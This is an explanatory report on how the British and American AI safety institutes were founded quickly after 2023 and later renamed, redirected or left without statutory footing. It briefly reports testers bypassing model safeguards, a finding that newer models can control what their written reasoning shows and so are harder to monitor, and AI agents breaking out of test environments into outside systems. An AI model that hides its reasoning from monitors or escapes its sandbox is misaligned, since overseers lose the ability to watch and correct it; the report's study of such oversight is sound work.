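# How fast AI governance bodies were founded after 2023, and how soon they were changed

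## What counts as a fast founding, a reversal and entrenchment

Since 2023, governments have created new institutions to deal with advanced AI. Britain and the United States set up government institutes that test AI models. The European Union opened an AI Office and wrote rules for the companies that build the models. Several American states passed their own laws, and a series of international summits led to a network of institutes. Much of this happened within months of the first public proposal. Within two or three years, governments had renamed, redirected, postponed or weakened a good part of it.

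Founding an institution in haste carries two opposite risks. Founders in a hurry make mistakes, which are harder to correct if the institution becomes entrenched soon afterwards. But haste may also leave the institution with a weak legal basis and few defenders, so that the next government can easily undo it, including the parts that work. Which risk applies to a given body depends on how its founders set it up, what legal basis they gave it, and how hard it would be for their successors to change it.

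### Why governments moved in 2023

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days and, by one bank's estimate, 100 million monthly users by January, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). Public warnings followed in the spring. On 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and for new regulators dedicated to AI. On 30 May, a much shorter statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists among its signatories the prominent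 AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Governments had hardly anyone on staff who could judge such warnings. In June 2023, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in Britain's science and technology department was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. That count comes from the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a team the British government had just formed under the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. In October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that only the developers were testing the safety of their models, and that the state needed its own people to do it. He declined to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood, and announced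 an institute rather than a bill.

A week later, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government announced a voluntary agreement with AI companies that included pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. Bracknell News reported that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary at some point, but that this was the time to move quickly without laws.

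A founding counts as fast if a body or set of rules is in legal force or operating less than about a year after it was first publicly proposed. The British institute is an extreme case. Sunak announced it on 26 October and launched it on 2 November, though it took over a taskforce already at work. The UK government had modelled that taskforce on the one that bought Covid vaccines, with delegated authority to make decisions quickly. Parliament did not have to vote on any of this and would not have to vote to undo it, which is the first reason to suspect that the same thing makes such bodies both quick to found and fragile.

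### Critical junctures and the rising cost of change

*The Study of Critical Junctures*, a political science paper by Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than before or after to affect some later outcome. The period must be short relative to what follows, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the next year.

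By that standard, it is too early to say whether 2023 was a critical juncture for AI governance, because only three years have passed. Capoccia and Kelemen also caution that a juncture is specific to a particular institution. This means 2023 might prove critical for model testing but leave product safety law unchanged. They add that a juncture need not end in change, because the old arrangement can be restored even when major change was possible. Anyone who studies only the bodies that survived will miss those cases.

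Path dependence would make the choices of such a moment last. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term narrowly, for processes in which each step along a path makes leaving it harder. Which side of the road people drive on is an everyday example. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. Changing sides in 1795 would have been fairly easy. Once a country has built its junctions, signs and vehicles for one side, and its drivers are used to it, changing is very expensive, even though keeping right is no better a rule than it was at the start.

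Pierson illustrates the logic with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. By the time the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw moves the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share eventually settles at a value that could be almost anything, and the first few draws largely determine it.

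In politics, four things play the part of the extra balls, and Pierson takes them from the economist W. Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, learning through use, the gains from doing what others already do, and expectations about which option will win. For an AI testing institute, these might be secure computers and vetted staff, evaluators who get better at the work, companies that plan releases around its tests, and a general belief that it will still exist next year. All of these take time to build up, so a six-month-old body has very little of any of them. Pierson accepts that governments can order a move to another path while switching is easy, and gives Britain's adoption of the metric system as an example.

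The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that costly mistakes of this kind should be rare where a better option is available, since far-sighted investors will pay to move to it. Pierson answers that politics lacks the means to make such corrections. No rival agency takes over a bad agency's customers, it is hard to tell whether a policy is working, and politicians who bear the burden of a switch now often leave the benefit to a successor. This answer is persuasive for old institutions but less so for young ones, because a politician focused on the short term has little reason to spare an arrangement that is easy to scrap.

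Founders can also deliberately make an agency hard to change. Politicians who expect their rivals to take it over may write rules that protect it, even though these sometimes reduce their own control. British ministers wrote no such rules for the taskforce in 2023. It was part of a department, under Treasury spending controls, and ministers answered to Parliament for it.

Entrenchment is the state in which a body or rule has become hard to change, either legally or in practice. Lock-in is a much stronger condition, in which a choice persists for a very long time even if most people come to regret it. How often institutions reach lock-in is disputed, and there are separate statistics on how long government bodies normally last.

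### Four kinds of change

Most of what happens to institutions falls outside founding moments and long periods of stability. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, argue that an institution lasts only while its supporters keep working for it, and that vague rules give everyone else room to change it. They distinguish four kinds of change, and expect the kind to depend on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block change and how much discretion the rules give the people who apply them.

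| Kind | What happens | Example | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Markets gradually push aside state-controlled arrangements in China | Weak blocking power, little discretion |
| Layering | New rules go on top of old ones, which stay | European governments add voluntary pensions beside the public scheme | Strong blocking power, little discretion |
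| Drift | The rules stay the same while the world moves | Japan's ruling party leaves electoral districts alone as voters move to the cities | Strong blocking power, much discretion |
| Conversion | People put the same body or rules to new uses | The YMCA turns from a religious mission into a community organisation | Weak blocking power, much discretion |

The theory gives a rough forecast for AI bodies. A unit inside a ministry is a likely candidate for conversion if its task is loosely worded and no outside party can block the minister. Conversion typically happens through recasting, in which a government keeps an organisation but gives it a new name and mission. A detailed law with determined defenders should undergo layering instead.

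Drift is a particular risk for rules that contain a number. Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Lawmakers treat this amount as a rough proxy for a model's capability. If developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold without any legislator voting to change the law.

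None of the four kinds of change necessarily weakens an institution. The US Congress made its equal employment commission weak in 1964, more or less by design. Officials and civil rights groups then took cases to the courts, and Mahoney and Thelen describe the result as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

### The ladder of legal bases

The power to block change comes largely from a body's legal basis, the instrument on which it rests. Five instruments matter for AI governance, and they can be roughly ranked by how much of this power they provide.

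| Legal basis | Who can undo it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial decision | The responsible minister, or the prime minister | An internal decision, with no vote in Parliament |
| Executive order (a US president's written instruction to federal agencies) | The sitting president | A new order, effective on signature, with no vote in Congress |
| Statute | The legislature | In Britain, a vote of both Houses and royal assent, though the Commons can usually overrule the Lords after about a year. In the United States, a vote of both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber without it |
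| EU regulation (a law that applies directly in every member state) | The European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, on a proposal from the European Commission | An amending regulation, which normally needs a majority in the Parliament and, in the Council, 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population |
| Treaty | The states that joined it | To change the text, agreement among the parties and usually ratification at home. To leave, often just formal notice by one state |

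Courts can also strike down an instrument on most of these rungs, and a higher instrument can override a lower one, as when Congress passes a statute that overrides an executive order. Codification means moving an existing body up the ladder by writing it into statute. A minister then needs the legislature's approval to abolish it.

The ladder measures formal difficulty, which can differ from political difficulty. A British government with a large majority can repeal a statute in months if it cares enough. The EU requires unanimity only for its treaties and a few sensitive fields. Pierson names that requirement among the highest barriers to reform anywhere, but most regulations need only the majorities in the table, so they can be revised whenever the Commission, the Parliament and enough governments agree. Although treaties are hard to rewrite, a country can sometimes leave one easily. George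 W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in the Senate.

Much of AI governance is not entrenched at all. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at the 2023 summit by the AI Safety Institute's count, is a political statement that does not legally bind any of them. The testing agreement reached at the same summit depended on the companies' continued willingness to take part.

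### What a government can change

A government can change five things about an AI body: its name, its mission, its money and staff, its powers or publications, and whether it exists. Each needs a separate entry because one can change without the others. Hogarth's team began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, while it was hiring researchers quickly. Another body could keep its name but lose half its budget.

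A higher place on the legal ladder protects some of the five more than others. A statute secures a body's existence and whatever duties it spells out. It does much less to protect funding, which legislatures vote on each year, and almost nothing to protect the publication of test results that no law requires. Cuts to this voluntary publishing are also the hardest to see from outside, since no minister has to announce that a report will not appear.

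A reversal is a deliberate change that undoes part of what the founders made. A new name alone does not count. A new mission counts to the extent that the body drops old work, so an institute that adds new subjects and keeps all its old ones has not reversed anything. Postponing the date a rule applies also counts, because nobody has to follow the rule until then. Drift mostly falls outside the definition, even when its effects are large, because it happens through inaction.

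This report uses "reversal" as a neutral term. If the founders of 2023 made mistakes, some reversals correct them, and a body would be worse if nobody could change it.

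## The British institute: from taskforce to AI Security Institute

Britain's institute was the first of the new AI bodies. Its legal basis is a ministerial decision, the weakest kind. In under four years, ministers gave it four names and moved it from one department to another, each time without a vote in Parliament. It still grew, and it continues to test leading companies' models before release, even though only ministers' goodwill protects it.

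### From taskforce to institute in under eight months

The UK government announced a taskforce on AI in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a government press release of 24 April, announced £100 million for what was now called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, trained on broad data, that can do many different tasks. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capability in them, and wanted businesses and public services to adopt them widely. The taskforce would spend its money on infrastructure and public procurement, and the first pilots in public services would start within six months. Its purpose had little to do with testing, and safety came into the plan largely as a way to win the trust that adoption required.

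Eight weeks later, on 18 June, the UK government named Ian Hogarth as chair and shifted the emphasis, making safety research a key focus for the months before the autumn summit. By November the original purpose had gone. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave the new body three functions, none of which was procurement or public service pilots: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers exchange information.

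| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The government announces a taskforce | – |
| 24 April 2023 | Ministers commit £100 million | About 1 month |
| 18 June 2023 | Ian Hogarth becomes chair | Just under 2 months |
| 7 September 2023 | The team becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce | Under 3 months |
| 2 November 2023 | Rishi Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute | Just under 2 months |
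| 14 February 2025 | Peter Kyle renames it the AI Security Institute | 15 months |
| 22 July 2026 | The government moves it to the Cabinet Office | 17 months |

The 2023 shift was a conversion and, strictly speaking, also a reversal, because the body dropped work that ministers had set it up to do. Sunak's own government made the change before the institute opened. No law defined the body's task, so the government was free to change it, and a later minister would be too.

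### The shortcuts and what they cost

Ministers did not need an Act of Parliament to set up the institute because they made it a unit of DSIT. A department can open a unit as soon as it has the staff and the money, but without an Act it cannot give that unit power over private companies. DSIT wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and did not aim to declare any system safe. Companies would share information voluntarily. The arrangement also did not guarantee that the institute would continue to exist.

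Hogarth came from outside the civil service. He had founded a start-up and a venture capital fund, and had co-written a yearly survey of AI since 2018. As chair he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, which helped the taskforce make decisions quickly. His technology investments created conflicts of interest, so he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and the government promised regular checks as the taskforce's work developed. The value of his direct access also depended on the prime minister's interest and time in office, and Sunak lost the general election of July 2024.

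The institute also had to compete with AI companies for staff. Its job advertisements have offered a "technical talent allowance" on top of standard civil service pay, though this is a concession within the civil service and can be withdrawn. In May 2024 Research Professional News reported that the House of Commons science committee had praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and had asked the next government to keep letting it recruit the staff it needed.

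The government gave the taskforce its first £100 million before appointing a chair. This start-up money came with no legal commitment to later funding, which even a statute would not have secured, so the institute has since depended on each government's spending plans.

This work depended on access to companies' unreleased models, and the government relied on the companies' consent to get it. By June 2023 companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access. On 8 November, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. He told MPs that nine leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford argued that companies could not do this well alone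 because they lack the state's secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats. They also face commercial pressure to release early, he said, since each month of testing keeps the product from customers for another month.

Clifford also mentioned a term of the deal called logging-free access, under which companies would not use the institute's inputs in any future version of a model. This matters because a government tester's questions about a particular pathogen, for example, show what the state considers dangerous, and a model trained on them might reveal some of that.

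Companies could accept such terms within months partly because the terms were not binding, and some companies did not keep to them. *MPs on AI* (Rowe) reports that the science committee found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. Access then improved, at least with the largest developers. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung), a November 2024 account by the institute's director and its chief technology officer, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute on tests of their most advanced models.

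Even with access, the institute has no power to act on what it finds. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch. Some of these, the peer said, could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic went ahead with the launch anyway, and asked the government to give the institute power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch, though Anthropic was legally free to decide what to do with the results.

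### The renaming of February 2025

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee and in a written statement to Parliament.

In the letter, Kyle (2025) removed one area of the institute's work, saying it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department was addressing these issues through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that organisations use AI safely and responsibly.

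He also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office to study how AI enables crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether "open or closed" (anyone can download an open model). And he stressed the institute's ties to the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

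Some of this predated the renaming. DSIT had put open-source systems within the institute's scope in 2023, and Kyle wrote in his letter that the collaboration with the defence laboratory was already under way. The renaming seems to have publicised those ties at least as much as it created them.

The institute continued to study chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Kyle also kept in its remit the more speculative danger that people might lose control of advanced AI, warning that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals or hostile states. The institute remained a unit of DSIT with no legal powers, and its access to models was still voluntary.

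Ministers presented the change as a clarification. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The founding paper only partly supports this. DSIT had set four priorities for early evaluations, and three fit Kyle's description: capabilities that help attackers, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The fourth was AI's impact on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Clifford had also told MPs in 2023 that he thought unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. So bias had been within the institute's remit until Kyle removed it. Freedom of speech had not been among the evaluation priorities.

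The change probably removed less from the institute's actual work than from its stated remit. Three months before the renaming, Ilott and Leung described the institute's tests as covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society, but did not mention bias.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw a turn towards military use. Big AI companies had just announced plans to supply models for national security work. Khlaaf pointed out that such models are a security problem, because attackers can exploit their flaws and may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear the systems for use before they were ready. She also wanted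 evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

Her point about independence is strong, although the problem is older than the new name. The institute sees unreleased models because companies allow it to, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The charge of superficial scrutiny has less support, at least for commercial models. In mid-2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the safety documents that companies publish alongside their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute had found. Models adapted for defence, which were Khlaaf's main concern, may get different treatment.

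Another objection concerns the work Kyle dropped. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI's risks to equality, privacy and legal redress were especially acute for already disadvantaged groups, and that no single body coordinated regulation. Kyle's answer in 2025 was that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. The government has since broken up that department. In the Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), it assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office but did not say where the two programmes Kyle had cited would go.

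### Beyond the name: money, staff and output

The institute's money and staff do not seem to have shrunk after the renaming, as they should have if it had been the first step in running the institute down. Transformer put the institute's funding in mid-2026 at almost six times that of its American counterpart, which had about $15 million for the year. That implies a little under $90 million. The £100 million of 2023 is a poor baseline for comparison, because it was a start-up sum for a taskforce with wider aims.

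More money was on the way by the end of 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists another £500 million from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. This money also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement gives no separate figure for the institute.

The staff also grew. In June 2023 the whole department employed one frontier AI researcher. By October 2026 the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Transformer estimated that the institute had more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

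The institute continued testing at about the same pace. Ilott and Leung counted 16 models evaluated in the first year, to November 2024. Eleven months later, a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025) put the total since the founding at over 30. The institute had therefore tested roughly as many again, most of them after the renaming. These totals are a crude measure, because a quick check of a public model counts the same as weeks of work on an unreleased one.

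Before it was renamed, the institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other governments and some leading developers adopted. It continued to publish after the renaming, and in December 2025 it issued its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported that the institute found safeguards were getting better, but testers could still bypass them in every system. The institute has never published everything because its results often contain sensitive material, as Ilott and Leung explained.

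The institute's research agenda best shows whether "security" displaced "safety", and the older concerns have survived. In late November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times (2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

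In December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. The institute found that newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their written reasoning shows. This research concerns loss of control, one of the four priorities of 2023.

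The February 2025 change was therefore a recasting with a small reversal. Kyle narrowed the institute's mission by removing bias as a topic, but its resources, testing and publications held steady or grew.

The institute's leadership and place in government have been less stable. Oliver Ilott was director in November 2024. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete. That month the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, who had helped build the institute, would step back for personal reasons from her full-time posts as its chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser.

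The transfer to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 moved the institute closer to the prime minister, whose office also gained a new AI Taskforce. The institute probably gained influence from the move. But the government dissolved its parent department and assigned it to a new one by announcement, which shows that no one else has much say in where it is placed.

Parliament's oversight also depends largely on cooperation. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it had requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. The reorganisation that summer may explain some of the delay.

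### The promised statute

Labour made two separate promises about legislation. One, in its 2024 manifesto, was "binding regulation" for the handful of firms developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July contained a similar commitment (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). The other was to write the institute itself into law. Ilott and Leung welcomed this plan in November 2024 as a critical step towards the "power and independence" their work needed.

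The government repeated both promises in its reply to the science committee's report of May 2024. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on proposals. But it described the institute's statutory footing as a way to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. On that description, a statute would have protected the institute from closure by a minister, but would not necessarily have let it demand a model or block a release.

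Ministers' answers to Parliament became more guarded during 2025. On 31 March the junior minister Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a question about regulatory powers for the institute by saying that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems. On 10 July an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and on 18 July Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. In October another MP asked about compulsory testing before release, and Narayan replied by describing the institute's voluntary testing.

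That last exchange suggests that the institute's success in testing models without a law lets ministers cite it when someone asks for one. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, the AI minister similarly told a committee that the institute complements existing regulation with a deeper understanding of models before deployment.

Parliament passed one relevant measure, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Rough noted that ministers had not used these powers by mid-October.

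Pressure for a full statute grew after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside computer systems. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the specific plans were narrower. The government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already under way, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight.

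The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, made the most detailed case for legislation. The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" and said voluntary cooperation and access to talent had made it possible. They also identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt a deployment. They argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The Lords debate in June had centred on such a disagreement.

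Legal powers might achieve less than their supporters hope. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A company could respond to a demand for early access by launching later in Britain, or not at all. Narayan pointed out that openly distributed models reach British users whatever Parliament decides. A company that now gives the institute more than a law would require might also cut back to the legal minimum. These are reasons to design compulsory access carefully. They are much weaker objections to codification, which would place no obligations on companies.

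Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in 2026, spoke about AI to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards. In its account of the speech, his office put international agreement first, through a planned "Manchester Compact", and promised to pass the cyber security bill, but did not mention an AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

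As of 6 December 2026, more than two years after the King's Speech, the institute has no statutory basis, and the government has not introduced a bill to give it one.

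## The American institute from its founding to its recasting, 2023 to 2025

The US government announced an AI institute on 1 November 2023, the day before Sunak launched the British one. Like the British institute, it was a unit inside a government department, with no statute to protect it and no power over companies. Its change of government was much rougher than that of the British institute, which Labour had promised to write into law. Donald Trump won the presidency on a platform that promised to repeal the executive order the American institute was helping to carry out.

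### An order, an institute and two agreements

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. He gave the commerce secretary 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's tasks included writing a guide to the risks of generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) and procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

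Biden's order also imposed reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Companies training the most powerful models would have to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report them. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duties would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that state legislators later reused.

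The Commerce Department announced the institute two days after the signing, during the Bletchley summit, which Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. According to *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), the new body would be part of NIST and lead the government's work on AI safety, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. In a notice published the next day, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (NIST, 2023), the agency began setting up a group of outside organisations to support the work.

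In February 2024 Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). The consortium opened that month with more than 200 members, including companies, universities, civil society groups and local governments (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*). By the order's first anniversary, the department counted about 280 members.

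The institute took its most important step on 29 August, when it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements would give it access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to work with the British institute on suggesting safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). By early November, a year after Raimondo's department announced the institute, it had begun testing models before release.

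It did this with little money. The institute received its first $10 million as NIST's budget fell by nearly 12%, and another $10 million in July 2024 from a one-time fund for modernising government technology, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*. In January 2025 it had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

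Shortly before the 2024 election, Biden made the institute the government's main contact for AI companies on voluntary testing. He did this in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), issued on 24 October. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists the tasks that came with this role, including testing at least two frontier models within 180 days, a deadline that fell three months into the next presidency.

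### The institute's legal basis

Biden's executive order did not create the institute, though many people believed it had. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported this belief as fact, as did NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. If the order had created the institute, Trump could have abolished the institute simply by revoking the order.

The text of the order does not support this. The section on NIST's tasks mentions guidelines, benchmarks and testing environments, but no institute. Elsewhere, when Biden wanted a new body, he asked for one explicitly. He told the homeland security secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, and cited the statute that allowed it.

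The department set up the institute under authority it had held for years, and the institute was "not a direct output" of the order, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*. The group had campaigned for the institute and so had an interest in its survival, but NIST's statements support its account. NIST described the institute as established "following" the order. According to NIST's page on its legal mandates, Congress had also given the agency AI duties before Biden signed the order, including supporting technical standards that promote trustworthy AI and guidelines for testing training data for bias.

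The institute therefore depended on a ministerial decision, as the British one did. Congress had authorised this kind of work and Biden had asked for particular pieces of it, but Raimondo's department had chosen to create a new unit to do them, and no statute required that unit to exist. In November 2024 the Center for AI Policy warned that "simple department-level action" could eliminate the institute or change its scope.

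The institute was tied to the order much more closely politically than legally. The department's announcement began "At the Direction of President Biden" and presented the institute as a way to carry out the order. Without the order, the institute would still exist but would lose its main official justification.

### Why Congress did not write it into law

Members of both parties tried to fix this weakness in 2024. On 18 April Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), with the Republican Todd Young among its co-sponsors. Her committee approved it by voice vote that summer. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) on 9 September, and the science committee approved it two days later.

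The House bill would have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, nine months before Trump's commerce secretary gave it a similar name. Although this dropped "safety" from the name, the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) found that the bill gave the body a broader mission focused on safety, while the Senate bill kept the word but concentrated on voluntary best practices for assessing AI.

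Neither bill would have made the institute a regulator. The House bill ruled out forcing companies to share data, and any information they did share could not be used to regulate them. It would also have expired after six years. But if either bill had become law, a commerce secretary could not have abolished the institute without Congress while that law was in force.

The House bill authorised $10 million for one year. Haley Stevens, a Democrat, thought this was far too little compared with British and Canadian spending. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, replied that NIST had spent only $5 million on all its AI work in fiscal year 2024, which seems inconsistent with the $10 million that the institute alone had received. Stevens withdrew her amendment, and the dispute did not delay the bill.

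The companies whose models the institute tested wanted it to become permanent. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the bill's supporters. More than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, joined a coalition calling for a statute to make the institute permanent.

The most prominent opponent was Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to MeriTalk, he said the Senate bill would establish in law a "radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by White House political officials and people from large technology companies. He proposed replacing it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order and anything similar. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that no other senator backed the amendment.

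Cruz could stop the bill without a majority. With little time left in the session, its supporters hoped to attach it to legislation Congress had to pass, such as the annual defence bill, and objections from a few Republican senators were enough to prevent this. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said he and the Republican speaker of the House had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but Senate Republicans backed out after their party won the November election. The final defence bill, released in early December, left out the AI package, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). Cantwell's committee did not formally send its bill to the full Senate until 18 December, near the end of the session.

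Young said that nobody had raised a substantive objection to the bill, and he offered to rename the institute. His offer did not address Cruz's main complaint, that the bill would extend Biden's approach to AI. The episode shows a difficulty with founding a body first and codifying it later. Raimondo's department could create the institute within days because it needed nobody else's consent. By the time Congress considered a statute, its opponents saw the institute as Biden's, and the procedures that would have protected a statute from repeal also made it hard to pass.

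### What the revocation ended and what it left

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. His *Executive Order 14148* cancelled 78 presidential orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order (White House, 2025). A standard clause in Trump's order preserved any authority that departments held by law, so NIST kept its statutory powers over AI standards and the Commerce Department could still use them to run an institute.

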